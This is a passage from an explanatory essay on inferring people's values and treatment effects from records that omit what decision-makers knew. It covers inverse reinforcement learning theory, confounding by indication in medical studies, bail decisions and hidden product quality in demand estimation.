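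Knowing the outcomes would help, but it wouldn't be enough. If patients on A did as well as patients on B, that would count against the doctors having given A by mistake. But it would also fit if the two treatments work equally well for everyone and the doctors have a slight, pointless preference for B. Both actions always work in the tail-light footage too, which could be because the driver chose well or because the choice didn't matter.

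### Why behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a similar problem arises even when no data are missing. They assume the learner has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. Their argument uses a planner, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best possible behaviour, while a real person's planner includes their biases, bad habits and limited foresight.

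The learner sees the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed behaviour. Behaviour therefore rules out no values without some assumption about the planner. They add, citing Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a system does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

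Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person values doing exactly what they do, at every moment, for its own sake. And for any sensible account of a person, there is an opposite account of about the same length, in which every value has the reverse sign and the person always acts against their own values. On that account, the doctors want their patients to die and are consistently terrible at arranging it. Since the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, observing the doctors in more wards wouldn't separate them. (The results about simplicity are less rigorous than the main theorem, because how simple something is depends on the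 language used to describe it.)

Few people would take the incompetent murderers seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reason for dismissing them comes from outside the behaviour. It comes from what they call a normative assumption, in this case that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want. They think simple assumptions might be enough, and note that people often agree when they judge each other's irrationality, which suggests that people already share some. The theorem leaves open how much has to be assumed. Very little is needed to rule out doctors who always do the opposite of what they want, but deciding whether a particular 25% of treatments were mistakes requires a good deal more.

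In practice, researchers assume a planner, usually the softmax rule, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it is. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward function whose predicted behaviour matches the real behaviour exactly. The assumed planner is robust to an error if the inferred reward function is still equivalent to the true one, for example by ranking all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens only when the assumed planner would have produced the real behaviour from some equivalent reward function. A planner that always chooses perfectly is not robust to any errors, while the softmax rule is robust to many kinds. A third common planner, which favours varied behaviour as well as reward, falls in between.

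The softmax rule is not robust to Learner C's error. Given C's estimate of what the drug does, the rule predicts a 58% treatment rate from doctors who want deaths, and a wish for death ranks policies very differently from a wish for survival. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that most planners in use are not robust to mistakes about what actions lead to. Behaviour reveals only how much an action is worth on average over its possible results, so a learner with the wrong probabilities for those results can match the average while assigning the wrong value to each result. The paper also finds that these planners are not robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person counts later rewards for less.

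These findings, like Skalse and Abate's 2024 result on slightly wrong assumptions, concern guarantees. A learner whose planner isn't robust may still get the values roughly right.

### Would a more capable learner find the answer?

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on an essay by Steinhardt, argues that a capable system would replace a bad model. He treats learning human values as a research project in anthropology, and says a system able to do that research would behave like a scientist. If its data points obviously lay on a curve, it would stop fitting a straight line to them and try other models until one fitted.

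A learner that considered the possibility of hidden information would be slower to conclude that the hospital's drug kills people. It could read medical textbooks, learn that doctors examine patients before treating them, and suspect that the records leave something out. Whether the doctors knew something that isn't in the records is a question of fact, and a good investigator has many ways to approach it. For example, the learner could look for a ward with only mild cases, ask the hospital to record severity, or propose a trial.

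A learner also does better when it considers the right model of the person. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After watching her put it off for six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. A learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs, never becomes confident of this.

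But the comparison with a curve breaks down when two explanations fit equally well. Points on a curve show that the straight line is wrong, whereas the hospital's records fit several explanations perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of two hypotheses after seeing the data:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If both predict the data equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, so the learner ends up with the odds it started with, however much computing power it has.

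In the hospital, the learner would replace its confident mistake with the wide range of possible effects that Manski's method gave. To narrow that range using the records, it could assume that the doctors are competent and want their patients to live, and infer that the drug helps the patients who get it. Or, if it already knew how the drug affects different patients, it could infer what the doctors want from their choices. The records alone support neither inference, and each one assumes the other's conclusion.

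Even when the correct explanation predicts better, the advantage can be too small to notice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could score 100%, but any small mistake about how the plan works might bring its score below 99%. A learner trained only to predict accurately may well end up with the wrong explanation.

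A capable learner can therefore discover much of what people knew if it can gather new kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring values from behaviour still requires an assumption, "no matter how powerful" the learner becomes. Asking the doctors what they want would usually help, but treating their answers as sincere and well considered assumes something about how people's words relate to their values.

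### A smoker with nothing hidden

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, the learner knows what Bob, a long-term smoker, would do in any situation, including hypothetical ones. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment could reliably make anyone stop. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or believe that he would start again regardless. The theory that he values smoking would still predict his choices well in a wide range of situations.

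Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think it would be wrong to infer that Bob values smoking, and that an AI system assisting him shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They don't regard this as imposing someone else's values on him. They think people's experience of addiction lets them tell a man who loves smoking from one who can't stop. They consider this kind of insight hard to state as a formal assumption, and even unlimited hypothetical choices wouldn't provide it.

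The example will persuade only those who accept that a person can consistently choose what they don't value. If values are defined as whatever a person would choose, the learner has made no mistake about Bob. But that definition also implies that Alice doesn't care about her task until the ninth day, and that a gambler who always picks the worse machine wants to lose.

One response, which Steinhardt and Evans mention, is to give more weight to decisions that people make after taking time to think, consulting experts or trying out the options. If Bob still wanted to smoke after months of careful thought, that would be better evidence of his values than his reaching for a cigarette this morning. This approach assumes that reflection brings choices closer to values, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning the approach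 into safe, workable algorithms is an unsolved problem.

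## Records of doctors' and judges' decisions

Real decision-makers may be less selective than the doctors in the invented hospital, or may keep fuller records. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where epidemiologists have long had to explain why useful drugs sometimes appear to kill people. Judges in bail hearings also act on things that no database contains, but apparently with worse results.

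### Diuretics and prostate cancer

Siltari, Murtola and colleagues (2020), in *Antihypertensive drug use and prostate cancer-specific mortality in Finnish men*, followed 8,253 men with prostate cancer for a median of 7.6 years after diagnosis. The cancer killed 837 of them. The researchers used a national database of prescription purchases to identify which blood-pressure drugs each man took. The database lists the date, dose and quantity of each purchase.

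In a preliminary analysis, the hazard of dying from prostate cancer was 2.61 times as high among men who took diuretics, which make the body pass more water, as among men who didn't. (The hazard is the death rate at a given moment among those still alive.) Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021), in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, didn't believe that the drugs caused the difference, because the ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before the end of follow-up. If diuretics made the cancer deadlier, the men who took the most for the longest should have done worst.

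When the researchers looked at each drug separately, they traced the excess to furosemide and spironolactone. Doctors often prescribe these for swelling and fluid retention, which are common in the last stage of prostate cancer, so many of the men were taking a diuretic because they were dying. Without the two drugs, the hazard ratio fell to 1.25.

The cause of the remaining excess is less clear. When the researchers allowed a lag of one or three years between drug use and the cancer, they found no statistically significant association, which would fit doctors prescribing the drugs late in the illness. But men who took diuretics before their diagnosis also had a raised hazard ratio of 1.31, and their doctors are unlikely to have been treating complications of an undiagnosed cancer. High blood pressure, something that goes with it, or the drugs themselves could be responsible.

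The raw death rates in this cohort are misleading in the opposite direction. Prostate cancer killed 12.0 in every 1,000 users of blood-pressure drugs per year, compared with 20.2 in every 1,000 non-users. This is probably partly because men who live longer have more time to start taking a drug, so long survivors are overrepresented among users. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. When the researchers counted each man as a non-user until his first purchase and adjusted for age, tumour type and other illnesses, users' hazard of dying from prostate cancer was 1.2 times that of non-users.

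### When adjusting for severity fails

Analysts could tell from the names of the two diuretics why they were prescribed. Usually they have no such clue and must adjust for whatever measures of illness they can find. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated studies of ventilated patients in intensive care to find out how good those measures need to be. With mild confounding, the simulated doctors treated 30% of patients who had a 15% risk of death and 60% of those who had a 75% risk. With strong confounding, they treated 15% of the first group and 85% of the second. The table shows the odds ratios a study would find without any adjustment. A ratio below 1 means the treatment appears to save lives.

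| True odds ratio for death | No confounding | Mild confounding | Strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

An odds ratio of 0.6 would lower a typical patient's risk of death from 35% to 24%, a large benefit that mild confounding was enough to hide completely.

The simulated analysts then adjusted for a severity score. The usual measure of such a score's accuracy is the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the score's accuracy was 0.70 and the treatment had no effect, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm under mild confounding, and nearly 90% did under strong confounding. With 10,000 patients, the figure rose to 100%, because the larger sample made the wrong answer more certain, as in the invented hospital.

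A score with an accuracy of 0.76 generally prevented these errors. But Sjoding and colleagues also simulated a population in which doctors could predict deaths with an accuracy of about 0.85. There, large studies with strong confounding needed a score with an accuracy of 0.85 as well, so the score had to be roughly as accurate as the doctors. Some real scores are, such as APACHE-IV, which had an accuracy of 0.89 in a general intensive-care population. But accuracy often drops to between 0.7 and 0.8 when researchers apply scores to new groups of patients. The Charlson index, which leaves out measurements of a patient's current condition, had an accuracy of only 0.63 in one comparison.

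In studies of real patients, an adjustment that barely changes the result can be falsely reassuring. Weich, Pearce and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of anxiolytic and hypnotic drug prescriptions on mortality hazards*, compared 34,727 British patients who took drugs for anxiety or insomnia with 69,418 who didn't. Among patients who received these drugs only in their first year in the study, the hazard of death was 3.46 times that of the controls, and 3.32 times after adjustment for other illnesses, smoking and many other factors. The hazard also rose with the dose, which normally counts as evidence that a drug is the cause.

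However, a patient who died in the first year couldn't receive later prescriptions, so this group included every user who died that year. Some of them may have received the drugs because they were dying. Across all users, regardless of when they took the drugs, the adjusted ratio was 2.08. After leaving out deaths in the first year, Weich and colleagues still found about four extra deaths per 100 patients over an average of 7.6 years, and they warn that unmeasured differences could explain some of these too.

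The same bias can make substandard care look safe. de Koning, Klazinga and colleagues (2005), in *The role of 'confounding by indication' in assessing the effect of quality*, asked a panel of experts to judge the care that Dutch family doctors had given to 28 people who later had a stroke and 58 who didn't. Patients who had received substandard care had 0.60 times the odds of a stroke. The stroke patients had an average of 6.1 risk factors, compared with 4.4 for the others, and doctors followed the guidelines more closely for patients with more risk factors. Adjusting for the number of risk factors moved the odds ratio to 0.82. The study is so small that either figure could be due to chance. Its account of the records is more informative. The doctors didn't know whether 56% of the patients had a family history of heart disease or stroke, and for several risk factors, about half of the information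 came from what the doctors remembered years later, when they already knew who had had a stroke.

*Do Treatment Quality Indicators Predict Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Diabetes?* (Sidorenkov, Voorham and colleagues, 2013) had much better data, including laboratory results, on 10,058 Dutch patients. Trials had already shown that treating cholesterol and blood pressure helps such patients. Yet after adjustment, patients whose doctors started or increased these drugs had about as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths as patients whose doctors did not. Among patients with the highest cholesterol, the hazard ratio was 1.43, with a confidence interval that included no effect. For drugs that lower blood sugar, the ratio was 0.73, a clear benefit. The difference may have arisen because doctors started or increased cholesterol and blood pressure drugs for patients who worried them for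 unrecorded reasons, or because a single change of prescription is a poor measure of treatment over three years.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at low risk could stay at home. It used records from 78 hospitals on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. The methods performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

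*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule worried the project's members. It was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a system that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who survived because of hospital care.

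The pneumonia models had the reverse of the problem with the diuretics. The Finnish researchers knew who took the drug but not why, so the drug seemed to cause deaths that were due to the illness. The pneumonia data recorded asthma but not the intensive care that followed from it, so asthma seemed to prevent deaths that the care had prevented. Cooper and colleagues had assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which fails for patients with asthma. They needed the assumption because all their patients were in hospital, so they had no data on patients treated at home.

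Testing the models on new patients couldn't reveal the error, because the asthmatics among those patients had received intensive care too. Someone discovered it by reading the rule, and knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd. The researchers could have corrected the most accurate model, a neural network, but they couldn't read it to see what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression for use with patients instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could change the weight by hand.

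Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a newer type of model whose parts can be plotted and edited. The asthma pattern was still there, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based method hadn't produced rules about them. Anyone who edits out such a pattern needs another source for the correct risk, since it isn't in the data.

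*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of this work, notes that the pattern isn't wrong in itself. It gives the example of an insurance company, which might reasonably want to know how patients fare under the care they normally receive. The pattern becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to change that care.

### Programs that learn treatment from clinicians

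The pneumonia models only made predictions, but in 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program that recommended treatments. It learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers rewarded it for survival and penalised it for death, so, like learner A, it had the right goal but had to estimate the effects of treatment from the records. They reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have recommended.

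That comparison has the same weakness as any other comparison of patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. Patients who got the recommended doses may have been easier to treat for reasons missing from the program's data. Gottesman and colleagues described a related fault in sepsis learners of this kind, which tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no equally ill patients who went untreated. This lack of overlap made the confounding worse, and the learners favored an option with almost no data over one with known bad results.

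Other researchers applied IRL to intensive-care records, trying to infer clinicians' goals when they managed ventilators and sedation or treated low blood pressure. These studies had no independent record of those goals, so they could check whether an inferred reward function looked medically sensible or predicted treatment well, but not whether it was correct. As learner C showed, a reward function can reproduce every decision and still have the wrong sign. Benac and colleagues took a more cautious approach in 2026, with a method that estimates how much information is missing but doesn't recover it. Researchers can test such methods by masking variables in data on low blood pressure.

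### What epidemiologists do about it

One common remedy is propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives the treatment, and analysts usually estimate it with a regression. They weight each treated patient by 1 divided by the propensity, and each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability of going untreated. Patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded characteristics count for more, because they stand in for similar patients who were treated the usual way.

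In the invented hospital, an analyst who knew each patient's severity would do the following:

- The 540 treated severe patients had a propensity of 0.9, so they count as 600 patients with 180 deaths.
- The 40 treated mild patients had a propensity of 0.1, so they count as 400 patients with 4 deaths.
- Together they make 1,000 patients with 184 deaths, which is 18.4%, the true death rate if everyone got the treatment.

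The same calculation for the untreated gives 30.8%, which is also correct. But if the records omit severity, every patient gets the same estimated propensity of 58%. The weights are then equal within each group, and the death rates stay at 28.0% and 8.9%. Weighting therefore requires no unobserved confounding, just as other forms of adjustment do. It also requires overlap, and the results become erratic when a few patients with very small propensities get very large weights.

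Other uses of the propensity depend on the same assumption. In an Australian study of osteoporosis drugs, researchers paired each treated person with an untreated person with a similar propensity. Alarkawi, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases*, point out that bone density predicts both fractures and death, but insurance and family-practice databases usually don't include it. No calculation based on those databases can balance it. Siltari and colleagues say that with tens of thousands of patients, propensity scores have no advantage over adjusting for each recorded variable separately.

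Another approach is to compare the drug with a second drug for the same condition. The analyst selects patients who have the condition and haven't taken either drug before, then follows them from the day they start either one. Since both groups have a reason for treatment, the main remaining assumption is that, among patients who look alike in the records, the choice between the two drugs is unrelated to their prospects.

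Analysts can reduce confounding by indication by comparing drugs for the same condition, but how well this works depends heavily on which drugs they compare. Siltari and colleagues note that doctors often keep insulin for later in diabetes, so patients who take it may differ a good deal from those who take metformin. In the Finnish cohort, men who took angiotensin receptor blockers, one type of blood-pressure drug, had 0.81 times the hazard of prostate cancer death, while other blood-pressure drugs showed no such benefit. The contrast is some evidence for a protective effect, because all these men had a similar reason for treatment. But 4.3% of the men on angiotensin receptor blockers had cancer that had already spread at diagnosis, compared with 6.2% of the men on beta-blockers. The researchers adjusted for that difference but couldn't adjust for any similar differences missing from the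 registries. The method also shows only whether one drug is better than another, not whether either is better than no drug.

Sensitivity analysis accepts that something may be missing and works out how much it would matter. Suppose that a hidden illness multiplies the risk of death by *k*, and that a proportion p₁ of treated patients and p₀ of untreated patients have it. Then, approximately,

observed ratio = true ratio × [1 + p₁(*k* − 1)] / [1 + p₀(*k* − 1)]

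The remaining diuretics had a hazard ratio of 1.25. If 30% of the men on them had some hidden illness, compared with 10% of the other men, and that illness multiplied the hazard by 2.4, it would account for the whole excess. Such an illness isn't hard to imagine, so the result is fragile. The anxiety and insomnia drugs had an overall ratio of 2.08, and an illness with the same distribution would have to multiply the hazard by almost 13 to explain it. An illness with that distribution could never explain a ratio above 3, however deadly it was, because it is only three times as common among the treated men.

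But a hidden illness could be less evenly distributed than that. In the study by Weich and colleagues, doctors had diagnosed sleep disorders in 28.1% of the users and 5.8% of the others. A hidden illness with those proportions would need to multiply the hazard by only 7.7, which a terminal illness could easily do. The formula doesn't determine which values are realistic, so the conclusion depends on a judgement that has to come from outside the data.

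An instrument can sometimes replace that judgement, and Alarkawi and colleagues describe using doctors' prescribing habits as one. If two doctors see similar patients but one prescribes a drug far more often, the difference in their patients' outcomes should reflect the drug. This works even when important information is missing, provided that the doctors do see similar patients and otherwise care for them in the same way.

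### Do experts know more than the record?

All these remedies would be unnecessary if experts' unrecorded reasons had nothing to do with the outcome. A doctor's mood might affect a decision without predicting what happens to the patient, and then it would be noise and not a confounder. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test to tell the difference:

1. Find pairs of patients who look the same in the recorded data.
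2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions turned out to be right.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the recorded data, shuffling the decisions within each pair of patients wouldn't matter. But if the real decisions almost always beat the shuffled ones, the doctors must have been able to tell apart patients whose records look identical.

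The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The data recorded only the nine facts that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. Admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

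By that standard the doctors weren't very accurate. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care. The doctors sent home only 1% of them, so their lower accuracy partly reflects how much worse they thought it was to miss a serious bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily. But admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of serious cases, almost as many as the doctors did, with fewer unnecessary admissions.

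Even so, the doctors clearly passed the test. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded data, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors, and the doctors had made the better choice in 42 of those. This result holds however one weighs a missed bleed against a needless admission. Alur and colleagues give blood thinners as an example of what the doctors might have known about. These drugs make bleeding more dangerous, but the score ignores them and some patients' records may not mention them.

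The test shows that the doctors used something beyond those nine facts, but not that they knew more than the full medical record. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful here. A patient in hospital is more likely to receive urgent treatment than one at home, and the treatment then counts as proof that admission was right. The researchers reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decided on the treatment, and that they could see whether discharged patients came back. These points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

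An expert may notice something important that isn't in the data and still be less accurate than a formula, because the expert combines the information poorly. A system that learns from choices would have been wrong to infer from the 55% figure that the doctors had nothing to add.

### Bail and the selective labels problem

Judges at bail hearings decide whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. They see the defendant and hear the lawyers, so they too have information that the database lacks. Their goal is clearer than most, because the law limits them to considering the risk of misconduct before trial. An analyst can therefore call a decision mistaken with less worry that the judge had a different goal.

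Judges' decisions are still hard to evaluate, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge senses trouble with 40 of them and jails them, and releases the other 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for all 100. If the judge's sense was good and half of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear, releasing everyone would lead to 26 failures, not the 10 the algorithm predicts. If the judge was guessing, the records would look the same, but the algorithm's estimate would be correct.

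Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around the problem that outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can then pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. It doesn't release anyone the lenient judge jailed, so the outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known. The researchers can compare those outcomes with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80.

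In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The results were similar in national data. The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts of each case, and following its predictions worked better than following the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from the predictions, where any private knowledge would appear, therefore did more harm than good on average. The researchers conclude that judges seem to treat noise as information.

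Average performance can obscure large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better, which suggests that useful private information exists in the courtroom but few judges use it well.

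The bail results are compatible with those from the emergency departments. The swap test can detect useful information even when the expert mixes it with a lot of noise, whereas the bail studies measure whether the mixture improves decisions overall. But for confounding, it matters whether judges' unrecorded reasons contain useful information. If those reasons were pure noise, they would work rather like a coin toss, and a simple comparison of similar-looking defendants would be close to correct.

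Noise can mislead a learner about values in another way. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan's finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A learner without the football results would see only random variation in severity, but one that had them and assumed that judges act on their values would have to conclude that the judges thought a lost game was a reason for a harsher sentence.

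### Intended and unintended effects

Studies of medical records often estimate the effects of treatments correctly. Alarkawi and colleagues report that several reviews, across a range of conditions, found broadly similar estimates in trials and well-designed studies of records, despite some discrepancies. Records can also cover patients whom trials leave out. Between 50% and 80% of people who take osteoporosis drugs would not qualify for a trial of those drugs.

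Records are especially useful for studying side effects no one expected. Bisphosphonates, the main drugs for osteoporosis, occasionally cause jaw bone to die. The trials were too small and too short to detect this, and most of the evidence came from large healthcare databases. Doctors had no reason to choose patients by the condition of their jaws, so confounding by indication was a much smaller threat. The threat is greater in studies of intended effects, as de Koning and colleagues note, because doctors usually decide whom to treat by considering the outcome they hope to prevent.

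This is especially a problem for inferring values, because the intended effects are the ones that show what doctors want. A reliable estimate of the risk to the jaw might help show which side effects doctors will accept once they know about them. But to learn how much doctors care about preventing fractures, a program would need to know how many fractures they expected the drug to prevent in each patient. That estimate depends on bone density, which the databases leave out.

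## Purchases: prices, hidden quality and what buyers want

Shoppers also know things that sales data leave out. Someone buying a car can sit in it, look it over and ask friends who own one, while the data may list only its price, size and engine power. Better cars tend to cost more, and people want them because they are better. An analyst who can't see the difference in quality will notice expensive cars selling well and may conclude that buyers barely mind high prices, or even like them.

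Quality here plays the part that severity played in the hospital. It influences both the price, which the seller sets, and the purchase. Economists usually write the utility that buyer *i* gets from product *j* as

uᵢⱼ = xⱼβ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where *x* stands for the recorded features, β for how much buyers value them, *p* for the price and α for the price weight, meaning how much buyers mind paying. The term ξ is quality that buyers can see and the analyst can't. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, describe it as including a car's style, prestige and reputation. The last term, ε, is the private extra that leads to the softmax rule. Under that rule, a product's market share sⱼ and the share s₀ of people who buy nothing satisfy

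ln(sⱼ / s₀) = xⱼβ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ

An analyst can estimate this with an ordinary regression, treating ξ as random error. But regression gives the right answer only if the error is unrelated to the price. With plenty of data and no recorded features, the result is

estimated α = α − Cov(p, ξ) / Var(p)

If goods with higher hidden quality cost more, the covariance between price and hidden quality is positive, and the estimate of how much buyers dislike higher prices is too low. If the covariance is large enough, the estimate turns negative, and buyers appear to prefer higher prices. Controlling for recorded features reduces this bias only to the extent that those features account for the hidden quality.

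Other hidden factors can bias the estimate in either direction. *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) gives the example of advertising. A firm might raise its prices while it advertises, because demand is stronger, or cut them as part of an advertised sale.

### Using a cost shock

Suppose a company sells olive oil in many towns, and some towns get a better oil than others. The analyst's data don't include the quality of the oil. Buyers value the better oil 2 units more on the utility scale, and their true price weight is 0.5 per dollar, so the log odds of buying at a price of *p* dollars are 3 − 0.5*p*, plus 2 for the better oil. Ordinary oil costs $6 and better oil costs $9, but a freight charge adds $2 in half of the towns that get each oil.

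| Oil | Freight charge | Price | Log odds of buying | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | $6 | 0 | 50% |
| Ordinary | Yes | $8 | −1 | 27% |
| Better | No | $9 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Better | Yes | $11 | −0.5 | 38% |

A regression of the log odds on price gives a price weight of 0.04, less than a tenth of the true value. If the better oil were worth 3 instead of 2, the estimate would be −0.19, and people would appear to prefer higher prices.

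The freight charge gives the analyst a way out:

1. The average price is $7.50 in towns without the charge and $9.50 in towns with it, a difference of $2.
2. The average log odds are 0.25 without the charge and −0.75 with it, a fall of 1.
3. Dividing the fall of 1 by the $2 gives 0.5, the true price weight.

This works because the two groups of towns have the same mix of oils, so the difference in their purchases is due to the charge alone. The analyst doesn't need to know what the hidden quality is or which towns have it. The freight charge is an instrument for price, just as varied prescribing habits can be an instrument for drugs.

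When analysts have several instruments, they usually predict the price from the instruments and recorded features, then use the predicted price in the regression instead of the actual price. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) includes the price of battery packs among its instruments because battery prices affect what cars cost to make and no single car model can influence them.

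### American cars

Berry and colleagues studied 2,217 combinations of car model and year, covering almost every car sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. They had no cost shock like the freight charge, so they used the features of other cars as instruments, added up separately for the same manufacturer's other models and for its rivals' models. A car with many close rivals has to sell much closer to its cost than a car with few, so the rivals shift its price without changing what buyers think of the car itself.

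To judge the results, Berry and colleagues counted the car models with inelastic demand, meaning that a 1% rise in price would lose less than 1% of sales. A manufacturer that maximises profit shouldn't set such a price, because it could charge more, take in more money and build fewer cars. In this simple demand model, demand is inelastic for any car cheaper than about 1/α, where −α is the price coefficient and prices are in thousands of 1983 dollars. Without instruments, the coefficient was −0.089, so demand was inelastic for every car under about $11,200, or 1,494 of the 2,217 models. With instruments, the coefficient was −0.216, the threshold fell to about $4,600, and only 22 models were below it.

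A price weight that is too low also distorts the dollar value of every other feature, because analysts calculate that value by dividing the feature's weight by the price weight. The weight on a car's size was almost the same with and without instruments. But the extra size of a 1981 Pontiac Firebird over a 1989 Hyundai Sonata would be worth about $4,800 to a buyer under the uncorrected estimates and about $2,000 under the corrected ones.

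The simple model has another fault, which instruments don't fix. If a Yugo and a Mercedes had equal market shares, it would predict that when the price of a BMW rises, equal numbers of buyers switch to each. Berry and colleagues therefore built a fuller model in which tastes differ between buyers. It implied elastic demand for all 2,217 cars. A 1% price rise would reduce sales of the Mazda 323 by about 6.5% and sales of the BMW 735i by about 3.5%.

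Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler (2015), in *Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference in Linear Models with Many Controls and Instruments*, later reanalyzed the same data with the simple model. They started with ten instruments of the original kind, then used a statistical procedure to keep only the variables that predicted well.

| Method | Price coefficient | Models with inelastic demand |
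|---|---|---|
| Berry and colleagues, no instruments | −0.089 | 1,494 |
| Berry and colleagues, instruments | −0.216 | 22 |
| Chernozhukov and colleagues, ten instruments | −0.142 | 670 |
| Chernozhukov and colleagues, selected from the original variables | −0.185 | 139 |
| Chernozhukov and colleagues, selected from a larger set | −0.221 | 12 |

Using the larger set without selection made the estimates worse. *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* (2015), a companion paper, reports inelastic demand for 874 models in that case. With too many instruments, the predicted price closely follows the real price by chance, including the part that reflects hidden quality, and the estimate moves back towards the uncorrected one.

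*Testing for Endogeneity* (2026), a Bayesian analysis of the car data, also finds a stronger price effect after correction. But adding extra control variables made its estimate smaller, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues got their largest estimate after adding them. The direction of the correction therefore seems well established, but its size seems much less certain.

### Controlling for the unexplained part of the price

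Petrin and Train use instruments differently, in a method called a control function. They first predict each price from the recorded features and the instruments, and keep the residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted one. Then they add the residual to the choice model as another feature. If a product's price is higher than its recorded features and costs would suggest, the product probably has some appealing quality that the data don't include, and the residual stands in for that quality.

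In the olive oil example, the freight charge predicts a price of $7.50 or $9.50. The residual is −$1.50 for every town with ordinary oil and +$1.50 for every town with better oil, so it matches the hidden quality exactly. A regression on both price and residual gives the correct price weight of 0.5. Real residuals also contain noise and unrecorded costs, so they indicate quality less accurately.

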